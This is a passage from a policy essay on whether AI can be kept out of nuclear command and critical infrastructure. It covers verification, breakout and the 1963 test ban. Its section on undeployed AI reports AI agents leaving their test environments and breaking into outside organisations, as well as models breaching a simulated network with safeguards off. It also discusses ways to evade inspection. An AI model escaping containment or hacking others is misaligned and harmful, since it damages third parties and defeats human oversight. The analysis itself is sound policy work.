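Compliance has been worse. In December 2015, the same month the General Assembly endorsed the norms, hackers opened circuit breakers in Ukraine and cut off power to about 225,000 customers for several hours. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack, which Russia denied carrying out. Pytlak's *Cyberspace and the malicious use of information and communications technology* found that malicious operations against energy and other critical infrastructure increased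 in 2021. However, criminals carry out many such operations, so the increase does not show how often states broke the norm. A representative of the German Council on Foreign Relations told a UN meeting that there was a "huge gap" in carrying out the norms on infrastructure, according to the UN transcript.

The norm also doesn't cover preparation for an attack. In February 2024 American agencies said that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had gained access to energy, water and transport networks, and in some cases had kept it for at least five years, so that they could disrupt them in a future conflict. China rejected the accusation. If it was true, the hackers could have prepared a large-scale attack without damaging anything, and so without breaking the norm, just as a country may build a nuclear-armed satellite without breaking the Outer Space Treaty. A new ban on attacks would add more to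 the existing norm by forbidding such preparation than by mentioning AI.

### AI that nobody deployed

An autonomy limit applies to software that an operator has chosen to install, so it doesn't stop an AI agent from hacking in. Agents have become much better at hacking in 2026.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberate weakness. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. An earlier version, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs it finished. The models had no human help, and AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally restrict their use for hacking (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). A setup error gave the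 models more access at the start than intended, and nobody was defending the network.

Zero Energy simulates a company's network rather than the controls of a power station. But attackers often start in the business network, and in May 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. A real plant may be harder to attack because it has active defenders and unfamiliar old equipment, but many local water companies have far weaker security than Zero Energy.

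Intrusions have also happened outside simulations. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments and broke into other organisations, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations. None of the victims had put these agents in charge of anything. A water company that kept AI out of its controls would likewise comply with an autonomy limit, but an outside AI agent could still break into its network.

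The UN norm also would not clearly cover a company that loses control of an agent during a test, because it applies to states that intentionally cause damage or knowingly support it. Neither the company nor its government would have done so. Rules on how laboratories contain their models would address this problem more directly than a rule about infrastructure.

Defenders of critical infrastructure need AI too, and a limit on AI autonomy should still allow them to test their systems with it. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes how researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used Claude to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant, which helps operators find weaknesses before an attacker does. It is harder to decide whether a defensive model should be allowed to disconnect a pump as soon as it detects an intruder.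 Waiting for human approval could give the intruder time to do damage, but acting on a false alarm could cut off the water. Governments could let the model isolate computers immediately but require approval before it stops physical equipment.

### Inspectors or certificates

Critical infrastructure has far too many operators for inspections like those under the Antarctic Treaty. The United States alone has about 50,000 community water systems, and a team that visited one every working day would need about 200 years to see them all. Inspectors could check a random sample, but most operators are companies or local authorities that have never dealt with a treaty.

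Inspection would also make attacks easier. To confirm that a model could not control a pump, inspectors would want network diagrams and the logic of the safety systems. CISA tells operators to protect this information because it is valuable to attackers and stays useful for years. A country that sent inspectors to enforce a limit on AI autonomy could use what they learned to violate a ban on attacking infrastructure.

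Alternatively, each country could certify its own operators against a common standard, and the others could recognise its certificates. Aviation already works this way. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, countries accept each other's certificates of airworthiness if the requirements behind them meet international minimum standards. The UN's aviation agency audits national regulators rather than every aircraft. For infrastructure, international auditors could likewise check whether a national regulator had competent staff, tested control systems properly and punished operators who broke the rules, without collecting diagrams of every plant.

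Mutual recognition works only as well as the national regulator does. The US Federal Aviation Administration certified the Boeing 737 MAX, and other countries largely relied on its judgement. The aircraft's software could push its nose down based on a single sensor, which contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. China grounded the aircraft before the United States did, and European regulators carried out their own review before letting it fly again. An agreement on infrastructure would need to give countries a similar right to stop recognising a certificate. For example, a country could limit the power flowing through a cross-border connection until its neighbour had fixed the problem.

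Certification of AI in infrastructure isn't ready to support such a treaty yet. CISA says current international AI standards are mostly for ordinary computer systems rather than industrial ones. In the EU, suppliers of high-risk infrastructure AI will generally assess their own compliance, so foreign regulators who accepted those assessments would often be relying on the company's word. A software update can also make a certificate outdated, so operators would have to seek approval again after any change that gave a model more control.

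The EU allows tougher checks in some cases. Its AI Office can enter the premises of companies it supervises, copy their records and order them to give it access to their AI systems, with help from the police if necessary. These powers depend on courts that all the member states accept. The United States and China share no such courts and would be unlikely to give each other's officials comparable access.

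Countries have less need to inspect one another under a limit on AI autonomy in infrastructure than under a ban on AI in nuclear command. A government that secretly let AI run its waterworks would gain little over its rivals, and its own citizens would suffer first if the system failed. Most countries could therefore rely on certificates for local operators and reserve visits for systems whose failure would spread. The high-voltage grid of continental Europe, for example, has only a few dozen operators, and engineers from neighbouring countries could visit their control rooms every year to watch a restart drill.

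## Whether inspectors could tell that AI is absent

States have rarely let anyone check whether they are keeping their arms control promises. Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, used an Uppsala University database to sort 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight. At the highest level, an independent body can enter sites and confirm what states say. At the second, states report on themselves and nobody checks. At the third, they can only raise concerns with each other. The fourth and largest group, nearly 40 per cent of the agreements, has no oversight at all.

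States concluded 17 of the agreements with independent checks in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, the New START treaty on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 with no successor. Wan and colleagues think adversaries accepted inspectors when they stood to lose everything from undetected cheating and had no other way of finding out about it. To verify an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command, inspectors would need a kind of access that states have almost stopped granting, and AI is much harder to detect than a missile.

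### Why proof of compliance is risky to give

A state could prove its compliance by letting its rivals inspect it, so fear of secret cheating does not fully explain this reluctance. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the obstacle is the other information inspections reveal. Inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating without leaving the inspected state much weaker in a war, and sometimes no arrangement does both.

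Coe and Vaynman set this out as a bargaining model. In simplified form, a deal without inspectors can last if:

chance of exposure × value of the deal ≥ expected gain from cheating − cost of cheating

Suppose a secret weapons programme has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding this year, and foreign intelligence has a 30 per cent chance of noticing it if it doesn't succeed. The chance of exposure is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37, or 37 per cent. Success counts as exposure because this calculation assumes that a state with a new weapon will reveal it to gain bargaining power. But a government that secretly let AI sort its missile warnings would have little reason to tell anyone, so its rivals would have to rely on intelligence alone.

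Letting inspectors in raises the chance of exposing a violation but also gives the other side information it could use in a conflict. Iraq faced this problem after the 1991 Gulf War. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein lived in palaces large enough to hide weapons work, and the office that had concealed the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took his obstruction as a sign that he had weapons to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

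A refusal to open a nuclear command bunker would be just as ambiguous. The government might be hiding a forbidden model, or it might only be protecting the bunker.

Some agreements have not needed inspectors because governments expected to learn of violations in other ways. In 1922 and 1930 the main naval powers agreed to limit their large warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear about any new one from spies or the press. The same governments failed to agree on limits for air and land forces, which would have required inspectors. Britain objected to inspection partly because it did not want other countries to find out that its stocks of war material were dangerously low.

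### Silos, stations and software

How much inspectors need to see, and how much damage they could do, depends on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) rates 24 weapons technologies on two scales. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a military use from a civilian one. Integration is how widely armed forces and businesses use the technology, and so how much else an inspector would learn by examining it.

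Long-range missiles became easier to distinguish from space rockets over time. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union was using the same rockets and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme, so the United States wanted extensive inspections, which the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed to limit their missiles. Coe and Vaynman attribute this more to better spy satellites. Both explanations depend on satellites being able to photograph silos.

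Satellites became harder to control. In the 1960s they did a few specialised jobs, and American intelligence could usually work out what each Soviet one was for. By the 1980s the same spacecraft might repair or sabotage a satellite, and armies and businesses both depended on satellites. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and which both armies and the civilian economy rely on. They put satellites in this group, along with drones, cyber weapons and modern biotechnology, and expect military AI to join it.

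The first three rows of this table follow their ratings, and the last two apply the same scales to Antarctic stations and nuclear command (NC3) software.

| What inspectors would check | Easy to tell what is forbidden? | Widely integrated? | How states check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile silos since the 1970s | Yes | No | Satellites |
| Large warships in the 1920s | Yes | Yes | Spies and press reports |
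| Uranium enrichment plants | No | No | Intrusive inspections |
| Antarctic stations | Yes for runways, no for antennas | No | Open access on site |
| NC3 software | No | Increasingly | No proven method |

As states modernise their nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, it is becoming harder to check them for AI and to do so without revealing information about conventional forces. In *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023) noted that many older American systems were analogue. It would be fairly easy to show that such equipment contains no trained model. They expected the replacements to rely more on software and perhaps to merge further with the systems that direct conventional forces. The Pentagon already plans to include nuclear command in a network linking sensors and commanders across the armed forces, according to Fujimoto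 and Benz (2026) in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. Inspectors searching the nuclear part of that network for AI would also learn about the conventional part.

The integration scale may even understate the difficulty. Governments can let inspectors into an enrichment plant because inspectors learn little there about the rest of the country's armed forces. A nuclear command centre could be just as self-contained, but inspectors there might learn how to stop the country from retaliating.

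### What inspectors could examine

*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, gives an early list of practical methods. The simplest is to open the equipment and look for chips designed to run AI. Inspectors would not have to read any code, though they would see how the owner had laid out the equipment and perhaps which suppliers it depended on. Mittelsteadt thought this method would work best on large systems that need very fast processing, such as autonomous vehicles.

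Searching for AI chips would work badly for detecting small models, because ordinary processors can run them too. Processing one set of sensor readings with a model of 10 million parameters takes about 20 million operations, and a laptop can do billions every second. Inspectors could also wrongly conclude that a machine is using AI, because many ordinary processors now include circuits for it. Finding these circuits shows that the machine could run a model efficiently but not that it does.

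Mittelsteadt's main proposal is that inspectors examine only the part of a system that AI must not control and trace where its commands come from. They would assume that the rest of the system contains AI instead of searching it. On a military drone, for example, they would inspect the weapon-release mechanism but not the fuel system. A checkpoint between that mechanism and the rest of the drone might let a navigation model send target coordinates but block any command to fire.

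The path to a launch circuit is easier to check if no software can change it. If the only route runs through a switch that a person turns by hand, an inspector can follow the wire. But the inspected state then has to reveal the wiring that an enemy would most like to cut. An engineer could also hide a second connection or add one after the visit. Physical isolation does not fully protect a system either, since the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian centrifuges that had no outside network connection. Many existing military systems are too interconnected for inspectors to divide this way, so designers would have to plan for the separation.

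Reading the code would in theory tell inspectors more than any other method, but it would also expose more of the inspected country's secrets. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) argues that even this would fail, because inspectors can only tell what a computer is doing by seeing the code it is actually running, and a determined government could disguise that code's purpose. Lin concludes that limits on AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable".

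Inspectors could at least check whether approved code had changed. A cryptographic hash function turns a program of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one line of the program produces a completely different string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the program. Inspectors could record the string on one visit and compare it with the string on the next, without keeping a copy of the code or learning much about it. The comparison is useful only if somebody has first established that the program contained no forbidden model. The owner might also present the approved program for hashing while running another, and every legitimate update would change the string.

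Mittelsteadt also suggests attaching a sensor that learns the normal pattern of a computer's electromagnetic emissions and reports any change. In research for the Pentagon, a similar technique detected malicious software more than 99 per cent of the time. But the sensor is unlikely to work well in nuclear command, because armed forces shield sensitive computers to stop others from reading those emissions.

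Logs could help check a human-approval rule. Each time an officer authorised an action, the system would record it with the officer's digital key and a hash of the previous record. If anybody later altered an entry, the hashes after it would no longer match. The log would show that someone's key was used to approve each recorded action, but it would also reveal how often and how fast the crew acted. It could not show whether the officer had thought about the decision, or whether a program had used the key. Inspectors could compare the log with what the machines did at a power station, where there are many actions a day, but a nuclear launch centre would have only drills to record.

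Inspectors could also interview operators separately and compare their accounts, or watch a crew work through an exercise with its computers switched off. A successful exercise would show that the crew can manage without AI, but the crew could turn the computers back on after the inspectors leave. Interviews and exercises would also reveal procedures and response times to the inspectors. Both methods work best when a government wants to be believed. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), South Africa's cooperation in dismantling its nuclear weapons programme helped the IAEA learn how to verify that a country has no undeclared nuclear facilities.

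Inspectors need to know that nobody has tampered with any instrument they bring, and the host needs to know that it is safe and will not record or transmit secrets. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) describes ruling out tampering as a problem that is still unsolved, even in nuclear arms control.

These methods are much better at showing that a human barrier is present than that AI is absent. Nuclear arms control made a similar substitution. According to *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026), American agreements with Moscow concentrated on verifying the dismantling of missiles and bombers. Inspecting the warheads themselves risked revealing how they worked. For AI, the equivalent would be to check the switch rather than the software. That could help verify an advice-only rule and, with logs, part of a human-approval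 rule. It would be almost no help in verifying an absence rule, because a model that only gives advice needs no connection to the controls.

### Methods for large data centres

The most developed recent proposal, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), describes six ways to check how a country uses its large AI data centres. That is a different problem from telling whether AI is absent from a specific domain.

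| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record traces of their own activity for confidential analysis | Relies on chips and suppliers that may not be secure |
| Network taps | Devices read the data passing between chips and compare it with declared uses | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Power meters and similar devices help show whether declared uses add up | Some technical problems remain unsolved |
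| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent accounts | Depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | States use spies, intercepted signals and hacking | Third parties cannot easily confirm the findings |

Each layer is meant to provide evidence on its own, so a cheat would have to defeat all six. States could start on the last three soon, but Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the first three until engineers make substantial progress.

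Baker and colleagues' proposal covers work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months. This focus on hardware is common because software spreads easily and can evade monitoring, as *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) explains. Baker and colleagues deliberately leave out smaller uses because checking those would require more precise methods and could mean monitoring consumer devices. They acknowledge that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military purposes.

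A model that sorts radar signals or opens a valve could run on one machine, so most of the six layers would miss it. Network taps and features built into chips might detect small uses of a leading model, but only on equipment that already had them. Whistleblowers and interviews would also be less reliable, because a small project has fewer people who could reveal it. The proposal would be more useful against a state training a very large model for military purposes, but a domain exclusion would normally allow that training.

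### The odds of catching a violation

Random inspection can work without visiting every site, provided inspectors recognise a violation when they see one. Suppose an agreement covers 100 control rooms, 5 of which secretly break it, and inspectors visit 20 at random. The first of the 5 escapes a visit with a probability of 80/100. If it does, the second escapes with a probability of 79/99, and so on. The chance that inspectors miss all of them is:

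80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96 ≈ 0.32

Inspectors therefore have about a 68 per cent chance of visiting at least one cheating site. If they always recognise forbidden AI, they have the same chance of catching at least one. If they recognise it only 30 per cent of the time, each cheating site has roughly a 6 per cent chance of being caught (a 0.2 chance of a visit × a 0.3 chance of recognition), and the chance of catching at least one falls to about 27 per cent.

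| Sites visited | Chance of a catch if inspectors always recognise AI | Chance if they recognise it 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 68% | 27% |
| 50 | 97% | 56% |
| 100 | 100% | 83% |

With the weaker recognition rate, inspectors would need to visit 68 sites to do as well as expert inspectors who visited 20. The 30 per cent is an illustration, because nobody has measured how well inspectors would do. It also assumes that the model is still there when they arrive, but even the short notice usual in Antarctica would give a site time to delete a file. If half the cheating sites removed their models before a visit, the 27 per cent would fall to about 14 per cent.

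Inspectors could also report AI where there is none. If they did so at 5 per cent of honest sites, 20 visits to such sites would produce one false accusation on average. Coe and Vaynman observe that frequent false alarms make a deal harder to sustain, because a state may face punishment even if it complies.

A 27 per cent chance of exposure may still deter a power company that would lose its licence, but it would do less to deter a government that expected a decisive military advantage. The calculation also shows why money for more visits may be less useful than research into recognising AI, or rules about things inspectors can already recognise, such as a switch.

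### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Better instruments would improve these odds, but they might also make states less willing to admit inspectors. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, argues in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that several familiar problems of verification make each other worse in the case of AI. His test case is an agreement between the United States and China to declare large training runs, but the argument also applies to keeping AI out of a domain.

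For example, the two countries might exchange logs showing that an officer had approved every change in the alert level of their nuclear forces. Chinese analysts could use AI to work out from the timings how quickly American crews respond and when they are slowest. The United States might then agree to share only monthly totals, which would reveal less but would not show whether an officer had approved every change. Opponents in Beijing could then demand visits to American command centres, which would expose far more than the logs did. Each improvement in analysis would let analysts learn more from the same data, restarting the argument over what to share.

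Technical evidence alone cannot settle the dispute, because governments have to decide how much doubt they will accept. They faced the same problem in 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections a complete nuclear test ban needed. Opponents of a ban pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. The method was real, but its effectiveness depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Critics of an AI agreement could imagine many more ways to evade it, and could present each one as proof that the whole agreement was unverifiable.

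Daley proposes several ways to slow this cycle, including monitoring that separates evidence of compliance from everything else and letting the inspected state check what the other side collected, kept and passed on. Arms inspectors used this kind of selective monitoring under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, when they had to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the legal SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how a detector told them apart by the neutrons from their warheads. This method relied on a measurable physical difference between the two missiles. Nobody has found an equivalent difference between forbidden and permitted AI, so it is uncertain how far such monitoring could go.

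Daley also wants independent teams to test possible evasions under conditions both sides agree on in advance, and to publish how much uncertainty remains without explaining how to cheat. Governments could then base demands for more access on results instead of speculation. Scientists from several countries did similar joint work on detecting nuclear tests for two decades before the 1996 test ban treaty. AI changes too quickly for that timetable, so Daley suggests short rounds of testing that could begin unofficially.

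His last remedy is a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity, with escalating penalties such as closer inspection followed by the loss of market access. Speed would matter even more for a domain exclusion than for his test case, because a large training run takes months, while connecting an existing model to a control system might take an afternoon. Daley does not claim that these measures would end the cycle. They would be easiest to try on power grids, where a mistake in their design would expose fewer military secrets.

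### What an unverified promise is worth

Some analysts conclude that states should not make agreements they cannot check. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that China would sign an agreement and then cheat, while American courts would hold the United States to it, so only the United States would give anything up. It cites German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's record of breaking arms treaties.

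The difficulty of verifying that AI is absent is a serious objection to giving up something useful. If the United States removed AI from its warning systems and China secretly kept it, the United States might detect an attack later than it would have with AI. The objection is weaker against a promise that no AI will launch nuclear weapons, because a government gives up little by keeping that promise. If China secretly automated its launches, the world would be more dangerous, but automating its own launches would not make the United States safer.

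Coe and Vaynman's model supports the distinction, because in it a deal can survive even when cheating is unlikely to be caught, if the expected gain from cheating is also low. They defend the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran on related grounds. Inspectors had thorough access to reactors and centrifuge plants but not to military bases, and Coe and Vaynman argue that imperfect monitoring may be enough when complete access would be too dangerous for the inspected state to accept.

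States can also make promises about conduct that others can see. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states manage behaviour where they cannot limit a technology. However, others can respond only after a violation. This may be acceptable for a rule about approaching foreign satellites, since radars can observe a violation before anything is destroyed, but the approach is useless for a rule about launching nuclear weapons.

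Lin prefers that each government restrain itself. AI is less risky, for example, when people have time to review its output, when they can check it against facts, and when the rest of the system still works without AI. A government can apply these tests to its own nuclear forces without knowing whether its rivals do the same. Wehsener and colleagues would add public pledges to renounce or limit certain uses of AI. They class these pledges as confidence-building measures, which aim to reduce mistrust. They recommend them, along with shared safety standards and crisis hotlines, because a full treaty faces so many obstacles.

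A published pledge would also make it easier for insiders to expose a violation. An engineer whose employer connects a model to a launch circuit can report a breach only if a rule forbids the connection. The rule would have to be specific enough for the engineer to recognise the breach, such as "No computer can send a launch order unless two officers turn their keys." A pledge that "humans will remain in control" would be too vague.

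Governments could read too much into a pledge. If a government took its rival's pledge that people will make launch decisions as proof that the rival's warnings also came from people, it could badly misjudge how that rival would behave in a crisis.

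## How prohibited activity moves outside the boundary

An exclusion can fail even when every party obeys it, because the restricted activity may move somewhere the rule does not cover. The best-documented case is the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but all three kept testing underground. The treaty still greatly reduced the radioactive fallout that had made people want a ban.

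### Three inspections or seven

Public alarm about fallout grew after March 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb at Bikini atoll exploded with a force of about 15 megatons, almost twice what its designers expected. The fallout gave radiation sickness to the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and to people living on another atoll, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. Talks on ending all tests began the next year.

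The talks stalled over underground explosions. Other countries could detect tests in the air or sea from outside, but they could not always tell a small underground test from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors, but the Soviet Union feared they would spy.

The United States first asked for 12 to 20 inspections a year, then for eight to ten. In December 1962, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered two or three, apparently believing that an American ambassador had hinted at accepting two to four. Kennedy (1963) replied in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* that the ambassador had mentioned only eight to ten. By March 1963 the Americans had come down to seven, but the Soviet Union would not go above three, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*. *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*,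 a newspaper report from April, described a Western offer of about 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year.

The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that negotiators dropped underground tests from the treaty in July, which removed the need for inspections. They then finished the text in ten days. The ban covered the places each side could monitor from a distance, so testing moved underground, where neither side could be sure what the other was doing.

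The negotiators did close two smaller gaps. The treaty bans "any other nuclear explosion" in the places it covers, so a country cannot evade the ban by calling a bomb test a peaceful explosion, as the Latin American treaty might allow. It also bans underground explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond the country's borders.

### More tests, less fallout

Fedchenko's *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2017* lists every known test by year, country and environment. The totals, which exclude the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, show how completely the treaty's three original parties moved their testing underground.

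| Where the three countries tested | Up to the end of 1963 | From 1964 |
|---|---|---|
| Above ground or under water | 455 | 0 |
| Underground | 136 | 1,199 |

The three original parties to the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty averaged about 31 nuclear tests a year from 1945 to 1963 and about 41 a year from 1964 to 1992, when the United States carried out its last. The later average is far below the 177 tests of 1962, but that year was exceptionally busy. The United States had already moved much of its programme underground by 1962, when it carried out 57 underground tests. The Soviet Union carried out only two underground tests before the treaty and 494 after it.

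Nuclear powers use tests to prove new warhead designs, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*. They could still do this underground, so the treaty did little to slow weapons development.

It did much more to reduce radioactive pollution of the air. *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation*, by the UN's scientific committee on radiation, estimates that the average person's yearly dose from atmospheric tests peaked at 0.11 millisieverts in 1963 and fell below 0.006 in the 1990s, a drop of about 95 per cent. Radioactive decay accounts for part of the fall, and the dose would have dropped sooner if France and China had not continued testing in the atmosphere. Underground tests were also smaller, averaging about a seventeenth of the explosive force of atmospheric tests, but 32 of them in Nevada still contaminated land outside the test site.

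In the treaty's preamble, the parties call general and complete disarmament their principal aim and say they also want to end nuclear test explosions for all time and stop radioactive contamination. They largely ended the contamination but kept testing underground, where rock could contain the fallout and scientists could still learn how well a warhead worked. Moving an activity outside the boundary defeats an exclusion only if the harm moves with it. Negotiators therefore need to decide which harm they want to prevent before they can judge whether a gap in an agreement matters.

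### Four routes for AI

If the nuclear powers banned AI from the launch decision, their engineers could instead use it in the warning systems that inform the decision. The ban would still prevent a model from launching a missile by itself, but a leader might order a launch because of a model's false alarm.

How much of that danger moves outside the boundary depends on how often people believe the model. Suppose it raises a false alarm every two years and officers accept one in 50 as real. A leader would hear of a non-existent attack about once a century. If years of good performance led officers to accept one in five, it would happen about once a decade. Commanders could estimate how often officers accept false alarms by inserting some into drills and recording how many the crew believed. A treaty could require such drills without restricting the warning software.

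AI in a neighbouring system, such as conventional forces, can also threaten nuclear weapons. In June 2025 Ukraine used drones hidden in trucks to damage Russian bombers, including some that could carry nuclear weapons. Some of the drones could reportedly use AI to continue if they lost contact with their pilots. A treaty that excluded AI only from nuclear command would not have applied to these drones.

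Armed forces would probably develop such weapons with or without an exclusion, just as they already had missile submarines when the Seabed Treaty left them legal. The exclusion would not have pushed the danger outside its boundary, but would not reduce it either.

A treaty that excludes AI from nuclear operations is more likely to shift AI into equipment with both nuclear and conventional roles. For example, the American F-35A fighter can drop nuclear bombs but mostly flies conventional missions. The air force could add AI to the fighter's planning software as a conventional upgrade, then use the same software to plan a nuclear strike.

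The negotiators of the 1991 START I treaty handled a similar ambiguity by assigning each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, however many an individual missile carried. An AI agreement could treat every type of aircraft or missile that can deliver a nuclear weapon as nuclear. That would close the loophole, but it would also restrict AI in a large part of a country's conventional air force, so the armed forces would resist it.

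Governments and utilities could also pass the work to a contractor. If a city may not let AI run its water pumps unsupervised, it could hire a foreign company whose AI sends the pumps the same commands over the internet. The city's residents would face the same risk, because a bad command would still cut off their water.

This gap is easier to close in a treaty's text than the others. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for the space activities of their companies as well as their governments. An agreement on infrastructure could copy that article and ban any AI system from commanding a pump without a person's approval, whoever owns the computer. Enforcement would be harder, since the city might not know how its contractor works. The city could require the contractor to disclose any AI it uses, as CISA already advises for equipment suppliers.

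The fourth route is to delay the prohibited use. A government could develop a model for a permitted purpose, such as controlling conventional drones, and copy it into a forbidden system when a crisis begins. The copy works as well as the original. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, and copying it over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes roughly 13 minutes.

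### Breakout from an exclusion and from a capability ban

Speed matters because other states need a chance to respond:

time to respond = breakout time − time to detect

After the 1963 test ban, the United States kept equipment and a Pacific site ready so it could quickly resume atmospheric tests. But everyone would have noticed its first explosion, and it would have needed a series of tests to gain much. By contrast, a government that copied a model into a command centre might benefit before anyone noticed.

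A capability ban can give much more warning. Under the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, a government that wanted a forbidden model would have to train it. An H100 chip can perform roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. At that speed, a run of 10²⁵ operations, ten times the treaty's ceiling, would take about a month on 10,000 chips and about 50 years on 16 chips, the largest cluster the treaty leaves unmonitored.

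The best argument for banning the capability is that a large training run needs chips, power and coordination, so monitors may find evidence before the model is finished. Daley warns that a system which detects a forbidden run only after somebody has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". A domain exclusion has this problem from the start, because every party may already have the model.

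But the breakout time is long only if nobody has kept a forbidden model from before the ban. DeepSeek-R1 exceeds the draft treaty's ceiling, and anyone can download it. A government that hid a copy could start using it as quickly as one that broke a domain exclusion. Better algorithms would also shorten the time needed to train a new model. If they improved threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, two years of progress would cut the 50-year training run to less than six years.

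Supporters of a domain exclusion can also point out that after copying a model, engineers still have to connect it to the forbidden system and test it, and a crew has to trust it. Cheating may also bring a smaller gain than secretly building the first superintelligence, which might give a government a lasting lead over every other country. A government that automated its nuclear launch would get a faster response, but also a higher risk of accidental war.

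These arguments are stronger for some exclusions than for others.

| Rule | What a cheat needs | Likely breakout time | Gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on training very capable models | Thousands of chips, or a hidden copy of an old model | Weeks or months without a hidden copy | Possibly a lead in every field |
| Advice-only rule for nuclear launch | New wiring, tests and procedures | Probably weeks or months | A faster launch |
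| Human approval for orbital interceptors | A different automation setting | Seconds | A better chance of hitting fast missiles |
| Ban on AI attacks on infrastructure | An order to an existing AI agent | Minutes or hours | Surprise |

The advice-only rule for nuclear launch compares well with a capability ban, because a government would need time to break it and would gain little. The rules on interceptors and cyberattacks are much weaker, since a government could break them almost at once, just when breaking them was most useful. A capability ban would not solve the problem of cyberattacks either, because companies have already built models that can carry them out.

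### When a supplier refuses

Armed forces buy much of their AI from companies, so a supplier might limit leakage by refusing certain uses. Anthropic tried this with its Claude models. The Pentagon had used them in connection with various military operations since 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The company wanted assurances that nobody would use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. The government rejected any restrictions, as Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

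In late February and early March 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. They also ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic sued in two courts to challenge designations made under two different laws.

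The courts have disagreed. The California court called the government's record "slim" and set aside the designation before it in August. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one, because it considered the secretary responsible for weighing the risks of new technology, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In late November, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree to rehear it, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*.

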